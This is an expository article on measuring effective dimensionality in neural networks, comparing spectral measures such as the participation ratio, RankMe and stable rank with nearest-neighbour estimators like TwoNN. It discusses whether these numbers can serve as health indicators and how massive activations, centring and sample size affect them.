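# Measuring effective dimensionality, information flow between layers and the separation of pathways in neural networks

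## What do these measures count, and what would make one a sign of health?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training then sets the millions or billions of numbers on which the network's behaviour depends. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. To learn more, researchers can compute summary numbers that describe how many dimensions the network's layers use, how information passes from one layer to the next, and how much its internal pathways affect each other. Some researchers also treat these numbers as signs that a network is healthy or failing,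 a claim that needs much more evidence than a description of the network.

### The basic quantities

Most of the numbers that training adjusts are weights. A unit (or neuron) in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 has an activation of 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so the activation is 0.

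A representation is the list of activations that a network produces for one input at one layer, so a layer of 1,024 units turns each input into a point with 1,024 coordinates. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own representation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, this representation is a running vector, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its result. If the vector is (1, 4) and a layer produces (2, −1), the next layer receives (3, 3).

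Most measures of dimension start from the shape of a cloud of representations. Suppose a layer has two units, and four inputs produce the activations (5, 3), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 2). Around the average point (3, 3), the first unit has a variance of 8/3 and the second a variance of 2/3. The covariance matrix contains these variances and the covariance of each pair of units, which measures whether the two rise and fall together (here it is zero). The matrix's eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's perpendicular axes, from the longest to the shortest. In this example the axes coincide with the two units, so the eigenvalues are also 8/3 and 2/3. In a real layer, each axis is usually a combination of many units.

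Singular values describe the same cloud but are computed from the data matrix, which has one row per input. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) state that, once the average is subtracted from a matrix of N rows, each squared singular value is N − 1 times the matching eigenvalue. The example has singular values of about 2.83 and 1.41, so the ratio of the long axis to the short one is four to one in eigenvalues but only two to one in singular values. Two formulas that look alike can therefore give different readings if one uses eigenvalues and the other uses singular values.

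Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. Suppose half the pictures in a set show cats, and a unit is active for exactly those pictures. Knowing whether the unit is active then settles a question with two equally likely answers, so the mutual information between the unit's activity and the presence of a cat is one bit. If the unit is active at random, the mutual information is zero. Ablation, by contrast, involves intervening in the network. The researcher removes a part, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and records what happens to the output. If zeroing a unit ruins the network's recognition of cats but doesn't affect its recognition of dogs, the network relied on that unit to recognize cats.

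### Three questions

Dimensionality is the number of independent directions that a set of representations fills. If the second unit in the example had never varied, the four points would lie on a line, and the layer would use one of its two dimensions. In practice, the variation along even the weakest directions is rarely exactly zero, so researchers compute an effective dimensionality, which need not be a whole number.

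Questions about information flow can concern what information a layer holds or what later layers do with it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, a 2026 paper on tests of causal explanations, points out that information measures answer only the first question. A unit may carry a full bit of information about cats even though no later layer uses it. When information is said to pass between levels, "level" means depth in the network, so layer 20 is a deeper level than layer 3. Other authors use the word for a scale of description. For example, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, call their measurements "system-level" because they describe whole groups of representations rather than individual features.

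The third question is how isolated the pathways are, where a pathway is a chain of parts that carries information towards the output. Answering it requires first deciding what the parts are. Neurons, attention heads (the components with which a transformer moves information between tokens) and layers are the obvious candidates, but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence against treating any of them as natural units, including evidence that single neurons and single heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A finding that two pathways are separate therefore always depends on how the researcher divided the network into parts.

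### Three meanings of "health"

The simplest meaning of health is low loss on held-out data, which is data kept out of training. Loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, repeatedly on the same eight examples. Its held-out loss ended at 4.43, compared with 2.53 after ordinary training, so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 1% rather than about 8%. Wang uses "representation health" for what dimension measures supposedly monitor, but judges damage by held-out loss. Wang treats this loss only as a proxy, because the experiments do not test the model's abilities directly.

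Health can also mean plasticity, the ability to keep learning. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters excluding the embedding table, on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens at each turn. After every full cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly its loss fell. At first most of the models got better at learning Vietnamese, but eventually all of them got worse, the two smallest straight after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) defines plasticity formally as how efficiently training closes the gap between the network's present loss and the lowest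 loss that a network of its kind could achieve. This definition distinguishes a network that is too small for a task from one that has stopped learning.

Health can also mean good performance on unfamiliar inputs. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then froze them and fitted a new linear classifier on top for classes the network had never seen. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on the new classes. This meaning overlaps with plasticity, because *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes loss of plasticity as something that can show up as a failure either to fit new data or to generalise to new inputs.

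Whether a change to a network counts as damage depends on what the network is for. When Wang trained the Qwen model further on school mathematics, its loss on unseen mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to about 1.10, but its loss on general instructions rose from 2.58 to 2.98.

The word comes from medicine, and Chou and colleagues explicitly want markers that do for networks what blood pressure and cholesterol do for patients. The comparison is useful as a research programme, but it doesn't prove anything about a network's inner condition. Physicians can examine organ failure independently of the marker, whereas "healthy" for a network is shorthand for an outcome that somebody has chosen. A measure is a health indicator only to the extent that it provides information about that outcome.

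### Six tests for a health indicator

A measure can indicate whether a network is healthy only if we know its range in healthy networks, and so far the known ranges apply only to particular groups of networks. Arputharaj and colleagues compared 260 vision models using measures that included RankMe, an estimate of dimension based on singular values. Across all the models, the rank correlation between RankMe and accuracy on the CIFAR-100 images was 0.24, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Within each of four families of architecture, it was between 0.60 and 0.90. A high reading for one family may be ordinary for another, and the researchers advise against ranking models from different families together. Readings can also vary between networks trained with the same recipe. Wang found that healthy runs differing only in their random seed were further apart than the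 noise within any one run.

The measure should also move in the same direction for every kind of failure. Otherwise a monitor set to detect a fall will miss failures that produce a rise, or even count them as improvements. In Wang's experiments, repeated examples raised every version of RankMe, while an excessive learning rate lowered the version computed around the average point. Wang tested only one small model with three seeds, but other studies have also found inconsistencies. Arputharaj and colleagues found that higher stable rank, another dimension measure, correlated with higher accuracy on photographs of food (0.41) but lower accuracy on satellite images (−0.26). They also found that models whose representations had lower intrinsic dimension, estimated from distances between neighbouring points, tended to be more accurate. Chou and colleagues, however, found that a lower effective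 dimension of the cloud that each class forms was a warning sign of weak performance on new classes. The two groups computed different quantities, so their findings don't flatly contradict each other, but they do mean that low dimension as such cannot be a symptom of poor health.

False alarms should be counted on healthy runs that were not used to set the alarm threshold, because a threshold that raises no alarms on the runs used to set it can still raise them on new ones. In Wang's simulation of twelve unrelated measures, each threshold was set so that it raised no alarm on two healthy series, but at least one of the twelve measures raised an alarm on 98.5% of new healthy series. Wang's early-warning monitor for the Qwen model also raised false alarms on the held-out healthy run in all three rounds of the experiment.

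In practice, the most important comparison is with the held-out loss. For a language model, computing that loss requires no labels, since the next token in any text serves as the answer, so dimension measures have no advantage there, although advocates often recommend them for not needing labels. A new measure has to add something, such as an earlier warning (which Wang's monitor gave in one comparison out of nine) or a prediction of an outcome that the usual score fails to predict. Chou and colleagues report the second kind of success for image models published with two alternative sets of weights. Choosing between the sets by their geometric measures identified the one that did better on a new dataset in 73.02% of cases, against 37.22% for choosing by ordinary accuracy. This gap somewhat overstates the value of the geometric measures. The second set always had the higher ordinary accuracy,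 so always choosing the first would have been right about 63% of the time, and the geometric measures indicated the first set in nearly every pair for which they gave a result. On corrupted versions of familiar images, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor.

A sign of health should also be the same for any two networks that give the same output for every input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the example of reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights, which preserves the function and also leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Rescaling a unit can preserve the function but change the eigenvalues. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) describes multiplying a ReLU unit's activation by any positive number s and dividing its outgoing weights by s, which leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the unit's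 variance by s². In the two-unit example above, doubling the second unit's activation this way makes both eigenvalues 8/3 and raises the participation ratio, a common measure of effective dimensionality, from 1.47 to its maximum of 2. Multiplying the activation by 20 instead lowers the ratio to 1.02.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied a more general rewriting to trained networks by inserting an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and cancelling it in the next layer's weights. On a set of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but on average between one and two of each point's ten nearest neighbours changed. Dimension estimates based on neighbour distances can therefore change too, even though stretching a surface does not alter its true dimension. Cain suggests using either quantities that no such rewriting can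 change or agreed coordinates, such as those in which the covariance matrix is the identity. Those coordinates would defeat the purpose of a dimension measure, because they make all eigenvalues equal and so give every network with the same number of usable directions the same score. The problem is most serious for comparisons between networks. Within a single training run, nobody rewrites the network between measurements, although training itself may shift scale from one layer to another.

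The same difficulty arose in an older debate about the "sharpness" of a trained network, meaning how steeply its loss rises when its weights change slightly. Many researchers took low sharpness as a sign that a network would do well on new data, until Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that one can make a ReLU network arbitrarily sharper without changing its function. Others then devised measures of sharpness that stay the same when the weights are rewritten in this way. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested these in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* and found that they correlated better with training settings, such as the learning rate, than with performance on new data. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on unfamiliar inputs.

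The last test is whether there is evidence that the measured property causes the failure rather than merely accompanying it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that none of the properties they measured in their language models consistently tracked the loss of plasticity. These were the average size of the parameters, the share of nearly inactive units, and the presence of attention heads that spread their attention too widely or too narrowly. In the 106-million-parameter model, the parameters shrank for twelve cycles after learning had begun to deteriorate. The 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse from the fifth cycle on without any growth in inactive units. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call their measurements correlational. Better evidence would come from an intervention that changes the suspected property, leaves as much else as possible alone, and shows that the failure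 appears or disappears with it. Chou and colleagues leave causes to future work, and note that physicians linked cholesterol to heart disease before anyone had mapped the pathways of lipids in the body. That is a fair defence of using a marker for prediction, as long as the conditions that tie it to the failure persist. A developer who wants to repair a network by raising or lowering its dimension needs causal evidence, because changing a property that merely accompanies the failure would not fix it.

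## How is effective dimensionality computed from a spectrum?

A layer's covariance matrix has one eigenvalue for each unit, so each layer of Qwen3-0.6B, which is 1,024 units wide, has 1,024 eigenvalues. Measures of effective dimensionality reduce this list to one number. Del Giudice (2020) defines it as the number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual dimensions, whose variances are unequal. If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, all the formulas below give 10. When the eigenvalues are unequal, the formulas give different results, which in language models can differ by a factor of a hundred.

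### Five formulas and one example

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. For example, if a layer of five units has representations whose eigenvalues, after centring (subtracting the average), are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the sum of the squares is 20, so the participation ratio is 64/20, or 3.2. The measure has been used in physics and in neuroscience, where, as Oskin (2026) notes in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, it describes the activity of populations of neurons. Its advantage over the ordinary rank, which counts every eigenvalue above zero, is that a tiny extra eigenvalue barely changes it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, cite a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is about 3, the three largest eigenvalues typically hold 70–80%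 of the variance, as in the example above, where they hold 75%.

Two other measures use entropy, and both go back to 2007, when Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that could take fractional values. They worked on signal-processing problems in which one adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank, and standard optimisation methods cannot reduce a whole number gradually. Their definition has three steps:

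1. Divide each singular value of the matrix by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1.
2. Compute the entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero if one share is 1 and largest if all shares are equal.
3. Take the exponential, which turns the entropy back into a count.

The effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change it. Roy and Vetterli illustrate it with a matrix of correlations among four variables. The ordinary rank is 4 unless neighbouring variables correlate perfectly. The effective rank is 4 when the correlation between neighbours is zero, about 3.1 when it is 0.5 and about 1.5 when it is 0.9.

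The definition applies to any matrix, and researchers have used it on both the covariance matrix and the data matrix. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so the five-unit example has one share of 1/2 and four of 1/8, and the effective rank is 4.0. The singular values of the data matrix are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, here 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. This gives one share of 1/3 and four of 1/6, and an effective rank of 4.76. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) introduced this second measure, RankMe, to compare image models that learn from unlabelled pictures. They credit the formula to Roy and Vetterli and add a constant of about 10⁻⁷ to each share to keep the logarithm finite when a singular value is zero.

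Roy and Vetterli also used a 1960 result by Campbell to interpret their number. Roughly, it is the average number of coefficients per vector needed to approximate long products of random vectors whose variances equal the matrix's singular values. For a covariance matrix, the singular values are the real variances of the cloud, but for a data matrix they are proportional to the square roots of those variances, so the interpretation fits a rounder cloud than the one the network produced. RankMe is useful as a score, but it isn't literally the number of dimensions that matter.

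Stable rank, which comes from matrix theory, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For centred data this equals the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, so the example gives 8/4 = 2.0. The simplest measure comes from principal component analysis, the standard method of finding a cloud's axes, and is the number of axes needed to hold 95% of the variance. In the example, 95% of the variance is 7.6, and reaching it takes all five axes. The threshold is a convention, and lowering it to 85% would reduce the count to four, while lowering it to 50% would reduce it to one.

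Now suppose the first eigenvalue grows from 4 to 1,000 while the other four stay as they were.

| Measure | Formula | Eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Eigenvalues 1000, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | exponential of the entropy of σᵢ/Σσ | 4.76 | 1.66 |
| Covariance effective rank | exponential of the entropy of λᵢ/Σλ | 4.0 | 1.03 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 3.2 | 1.01 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / largest σ² | 2.0 | 1.004 |
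| 95% count | smallest k whose top k eigenvalues hold 95% | 5 | 1 |

(λ stands for the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and σ for the singular values of the data matrix, here centred.)

The four small directions have the same variance in both columns, but all five measures fall because each depends on the directions' shares of the total variance.

### Why squaring matters

If a cloud of points is ten times as long in one direction as in another, the singular values differ by a factor of 10, the eigenvalues by 100 and the squared eigenvalues in the participation ratio's denominator by 10,000. Each squaring increases the relative weight of the longest direction, so RankMe, which uses the unsquared singular values, reacts least to a single large direction.

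*ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure* (2026) shows that three of the measures belong to a single family, based on Alfréd Rényi's generalised entropy. A parameter called the order sets how strongly the large shares count. For the eigenvalues, order 1 gives the covariance effective rank, order 2 the participation ratio, and an infinite order the stable rank, which depends only on the largest share. In the example, the value falls from 4.0 to 3.2 to 2.0 as the order rises. The participation ratio cannot exceed the covariance effective rank, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out, and the two are equal if all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) distinguishes the singular values of a matrix from those of the matrix multiplied by its own transpose,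 which are the squares of the first. RankMe uses the singular values and the covariance effective rank uses their squares, so changing the order cannot turn one into the other.

The name of a measure doesn't reliably show whether it was computed from singular values or eigenvalues. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses "effective rank" for the entropy of the singular values of centred activations and reports it as a fraction of the layer's width. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* uses the same name, also citing Roy and Vetterli, for the entropy of eigenvalues. The five-unit layer would score 4.76 with singular values and 4.0 with eigenvalues. "Participation ratio" is also ambiguous. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, analyse the matrix of a least-squares predictor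 with a participation ratio computed from singular values, which would give the five-unit layer 4.5 rather than the 3.2 computed from eigenvalues.

All five measures depend only on shares, so they are also unaffected by the overall size of the cloud, and a cloud with very little variation can have a high effective dimensionality. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found an example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a study of how varied language models' answers are. They asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics, 50 from each model per topic, and turned every answer into a vector with a text-embedding model. Within each model, the answers about time were the most tightly packed of any topic. They also had the highest participation ratio and the second-highest effective rank. Most of them compared time to a river, and the small differences that remained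 pointed in many directions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore ranked the topics' diversity by total variance instead of dimension.

### Massive activations

The spectrum in the middle of a real language model can be even more skewed than the column with the eigenvalue of 1,000. Wang fed 256 passages to Qwen3-0.6B, before any of the damaging training described earlier, and collected the representation of every token, about 31,000 in total. At layer 14 of 28, one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The covariance effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, while RankMe was 120.

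A covariance effective rank of 1.06 gives almost no information about the other 1,023 directions. If the top direction holds 99.5% of the variance, the covariance effective rank can only range from 1.03, when all the remaining variance lies along one other direction, to 1.07, when it is spread evenly across all of them. A monitor would have to detect changes within that interval. With the same top share, RankMe on centred data could range from about 1.3 to about 230. This supports Wang's conclusion that RankMe has a usable range at this layer and the covariance effective rank does not.

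The cause is massive activations, a few enormous values in the representations of a few tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traced them to the feed-forward part (which processes each token separately) of one layer in each model. The values then persist in the residual stream through later layers.

One such token is enough to dominate the spectrum, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves this for a massive activation on the first token. The largest squared singular value is the sum of the tokens' squared projections onto the direction that maximizes that sum. Projecting onto the massive token's own direction gives at least M, the token's squared length. The top direction therefore holds at least M/(M + R) of the total, where R is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. For example, with one token of length 1,000 and 999 tokens of length 10,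 M is 1,000,000 and R is 99,900, so at least 90.9% of the total lies along one direction, whatever the other tokens represent. If several tokens are massive, the effective rank falls to roughly their number or lower.

Training creates this pattern. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of variance along the first axis at every layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. The share is 5% in the embeddings, where the model first turns tokens into vectors, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3. It stays above 85% until layer 8 and is 6% after the final normalisation step. In three untrained copies with random weights, it is about 4–5% at every layer. Stable rank on centred data is 1 divided by this share, so the trained model's stable rank is about 20 in the embeddings, 1.1 at layer 3 and 17 at the end. Someone who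 saw only the first few layers might diagnose a severe collapse in a model that is working normally.

According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, whereas those in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B grow gradually to only 30 or 40 in the final layers. In models with large middle-layer activations, one or two axes hold 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while models without them need hundreds. Comparing raw dimensions between Qwen and Llama would therefore mostly show whether a model has massive activations.

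### Scaling the tokens

Wang scales every token vector to the same length before computing the covariance, dividing each by the root mean square of its coordinates, so that a massive token counts no more than any other. At layer 14, this reduces the top direction's share from 99.5% to 5.8% and raises the covariance effective rank from 1.06 to 309 and RankMe from 120 to 718. At the last layer, scaling changes almost nothing (193 becomes 192) because Wang reads that layer after the model's final normalisation, which has already evened out the lengths.

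Scaling also reverses the order of the two layers. In the raw representations, the last layer seems to use far more dimensions than layer 14 (193 compared with 1.06). After scaling, layer 14 uses more (309 compared with 192). Both measurements are valid, but the raw one includes differences in length between token vectors, while the scaled one reflects only their directions. Many transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer's computation, so the scaled version is probably closer to what the next layer works with, but it would miss a fault that changed only the lengths.

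Wang chose not to also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. That would give every unit the same variance, and unequal variance between units is part of what these measures are supposed to detect.

### Centring

The original form of RankMe uses the data matrix without subtracting the average, so it counts the cloud's distance from the origin as spread. In the four-point example from the previous section, whose average is (3, 3), the centred singular values are 2.83 and 1.41, which give a RankMe of 1.89. Without centring, the singular values are 8.78 and 2.21, and RankMe falls to 1.65 because the direction from the origin to the average dominates.

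Centring can change whether RankMe rises or falls during training. Suppose training moves those four points so that their average is at the origin, and shrinks the cloud's short axis by a quarter. The centred RankMe falls from 1.89 to 1.80 because the cloud is more elongated, while the uncentred RankMe rises from 1.65 to 1.80 because the points' average is no longer large. Something similar may have happened in Wang's runs with an excessive learning rate, where the uncentred version rose with two of the three random seeds although the centred version fell. Wang remarks that papers rarely report whether the matrix was centred.

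Subtracting the average does not solve the problem of massive activations, though. If one token in each of Wang's 256 passages has massive activations, such tokens make up less than 1% of the rows, so the average lies close to the ordinary tokens and far from the massive ones. Centring would then remove less than 1% of the massive tokens' contribution. The audit's results fit this explanation, since the two versions of RankMe are nearly equal at the raw layer 14 (120 and 121) and further apart at the last layer (771 and 823).

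### Too few examples

After centring, N examples span at most N − 1 dimensions, however many the network uses, just as two points always lie on a line and three on a plane. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, used 200 questions per test on layers thousands of units wide, so no dimensionality measure computed from the covariance could have exceeded 199. Vera acknowledges this limit and repeated the calculation with 25 to 200 questions. The main differences between prompting conditions kept their direction.

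The measured participation ratio is biased downward even when the true value is well below the ceiling. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule in which 1 divided by the measured value equals 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true value), where P is the number of inputs and Q is the number of neurons recorded. Every unit in an artificial network can be recorded, unlike in a brain, so the number of inputs is the main concern. If the true value is 100 and the 1/Q term is ignored, 50 inputs give a measured value of about 33, and 483 inputs give about 83.

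The rule also shows that Vera's check, repeating a calculation with fewer examples, can confirm which condition is higher but can't give a trustworthy estimate of how much higher. If two conditions have true participation ratios of 50 and 200, the measured values would be about 17 and 22 with 25 inputs, and about 40 and 100 with 200 inputs. The order is right in both cases, but with 25 inputs the higher value appears only about one third larger, when it is actually four times as large. The rule assumes that all representations have similar lengths, so it should not be applied to raw layers with massive activations.

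The bias arises because a small sample contains too many comparisons of an input with itself. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is proportional to the average squared overlap between the representations of two inputs. In a sample of P inputs, one in every P pairs matches an input with itself, so its overlap is complete. When P is small, these pairs inflate the denominator of the participation ratio and make the ratio too small. Chun and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over different inputs, and they correct the numerator in the same way. With centred data, the calculation uses groups of four inputs, so the sample must contain at least four.

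They first tested the corrected estimator on artificial data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, and it gave values close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. They then applied it to Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as they reduced the number of sentences. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary formula gave values that were much too low, though the profile across layers kept its shape. Nobody knows the true dimension of Llama's representations, so this test shows only that the estimate is stable.

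Noise has the opposite effect and raises the participation ratio. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each data point is a token's representation averaged over many contexts, and the error in these averages adds roughly the same variance to every direction. This pulls the participation ratio up towards the full width of the layer. For example, in a layer of 1,000 units with ten real directions of variance 1, noise with a variance of only 0.01 in every direction raises the ratio from 10 to about 39. In the models compared there, the variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training seeds, so the error could have been mistaken for a real difference between models. *Through the Looking Glass* corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves, averaging each half separately and computing the covariance between the halves. Errors in one half are unrelated to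 errors in the other, so they cancel on average. Chun and colleagues offer a similar correction that needs two recordings of the same inputs.

Neither method transfers directly to RankMe, which is based on Shannon's entropy. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* explains that the other effective ranks in this family are ratios of standard matrix norms, so a good estimate of the norms gives a good estimate of the rank. The practical alternative for RankMe is to use a large sample. Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 images gave a highly accurate estimate, and Wang used 31,000 tokens, about thirty times the width of the model.

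### Tokens, layers and texts

"The dimension of a model" is shorthand for the dimension of one cloud of points, and the researcher decides which points are in it. Wang included every token except padding, the filler that makes passages equally long. Vera used only the last token of each prompt, and Chun and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence. If the massive activations are on the first token, clouds made only of last tokens exclude them.

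The choice of tokens could explain why studies disagree about how dimension changes with depth. Oskin trained 12-layer language models and found that the participation ratio dropped to about ten in the middle of the network and reached seventy or more at the last layer. In Llama 3, Chun and colleagues found that it rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The models also differ in size and training, so the choice of tokens is only one possible explanation, but Wang's audit shows that the treatment of massive tokens can be enough to reverse a profile.

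Even "the last layer" is ambiguous. In Pythia-160M, the first axis holds 64% of the last layer's variance before the final normalisation and 6% after it. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe on the output of a projector, a set of extra layers used only during training, and use it to predict how well the layers beneath the projector will perform. Researchers who summarise several layers in one figure must also decide how to weight them. Vera weights each layer by its total variance. If one layer has a participation ratio of 1 and a total variance of 1,000, and another has a participation ratio of 100 and a total variance of 10, the weighted average is about 2.

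Effective dimensionality also depends on the texts used. In the metaphor study, the number of axes needed to hold 90% of the variance ranged from 60 to 110 across the twelve topics, although each topic had the same number of answers. The effect of mixing different kinds of text is harder to predict, because the variance of a mixture is the variance within each kind plus the variance between their averages. The variance between averages can add new directions, or it can make one direction's variance much larger than the rest. Suppose two groups of texts each fill ten directions with variance 1, and their averages lie 20 units apart along one of those directions. Each group has a participation ratio of 10, but the two combined have a ratio of 1.2. Chun and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing each language separately and averaging the results.

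Averaging over batches can also understate the dimension. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes the effective rank for each batch of tokens and reports the mean. If one batch varies only along one direction and the next only along another, each has an effective rank of 1, so the mean is 1, although the two batches together span two dimensions. The result also depends on the batch size, since a batch of 100 tokens cannot have an effective rank above 100.

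### What a paper should report

A reader can compare two published values only if both papers give the formula, including whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values, and say whether the authors centred the data and scaled the tokens. The papers should also name the layer and, if it is the last one, say whether the authors measured it before or after the final normalisation. They should give the source of the text, the rule for choosing tokens, the number of tokens relative to the layer's width, and whether the authors pooled the data or averaged over batches or groups. If the number of examples isn't many times the measured dimension, the paper should include a bias-corrected estimate, or at least show how the value changes with sample size.

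The share of variance along the first axis is worth reporting alongside any of these measures. It takes almost no extra computation, its reciprocal is the stable rank of centred data, and a value near 100% means that the covariance effective rank and the participation ratio can hardly be above 1. Publishing the whole spectrum, centred and uncentred, would be better still, because anyone could then compute every measure in the table. This would not correct for differences in the choice of tokens or text, however, and even results from identical protocols are not always meaningfully comparable. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same training method, because rank is not the only thing that determines how well a model performs.

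## What do nearest-neighbour estimates show about dimension across layers?

Points spread evenly around a circle have the same variance in both directions of the plane, so their participation ratio is 2. But the circle itself has only one dimension, because a single number, the angle, is enough to locate any point on it. Measures based on the spectrum count the straight directions along which a cloud of points extends, and a curve that bends enough can extend along every direction in the space. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface itself, however curved it is. *Lizard Brain* (2020), a paper on data sets with complicated shapes, notes that intrinsic dimension has no agreed mathematical definition. Most researchers who study neural networks estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points, because a small enough piece of a curved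 surface is nearly flat.

### The ratio of two distances

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, a widely used estimator that needs only two distances per point. These are the distance r₁ to the point's nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second-nearest, and μ is the ratio r₂/r₁. If the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, a ball of radius r₂ around a point contains only one other point, the nearest neighbour, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio μ is greater than x exactly when that neighbour lies within the smaller ball of radius r₂/x. The smaller ball has x⁻ᵈ times the volume of the larger one, so the probability that μ is greater than x is x⁻ᵈ.

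For points on a line, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for half of the points. This fraction falls to a quarter on a plane and to about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. It doesn't depend on the density of the points, because packing them more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor.

The value of d that makes N observed ratios most likely is N divided by the sum of their natural logarithms. For example, if five points have ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 1.1, 2.0 and 1.3, the logarithms add up to 1.64 and the estimate is 5/1.64, or about 3.05. Five points are far too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 6.3. Facco and colleagues instead sort the ratios and fit a straight line whose slope is the dimension. The line gives about 3.7 for these five points, leaving out the largest ratio, which cannot be plotted.

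Facco and colleagues tested TwoNN on artificial data sets of 2,500 points. It gave 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme outliers, it gave only 6.05, because a few points had very large ratios that tilted the fitted line. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised the estimate to 22.16, and they made this trimming part of the method.

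Massive activations distort TwoNN less than they distort the spectrum. One massive token among a thousand contributes only one of the thousand ratios, and that ratio is close to 1 because all the other tokens are about equally far from it. It therefore adds almost nothing to the sum of logarithms.

### Noise and the size of the neighbourhood

TwoNN assumes that the density of points is roughly constant out to each point's second-nearest neighbour. This becomes less realistic as the dimension rises, because the same number of points lie further apart. The resulting error can be in either direction. Facco and colleagues report overestimates for Gaussian clouds and for cubes with sharp edges, while Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, found that TwoNN underestimated the dimension of synthetic data.

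Noise is a harder problem because the correct dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat plane and added a tiny amount of noise in 20 other directions. When they used random subsets of about 1,000 points, neighbours were far enough apart that the noise was negligible, and the estimate was 2. With more points, neighbours were so close together that noise made up much of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the calculation at different sample sizes to look for a range where the estimate stays constant.

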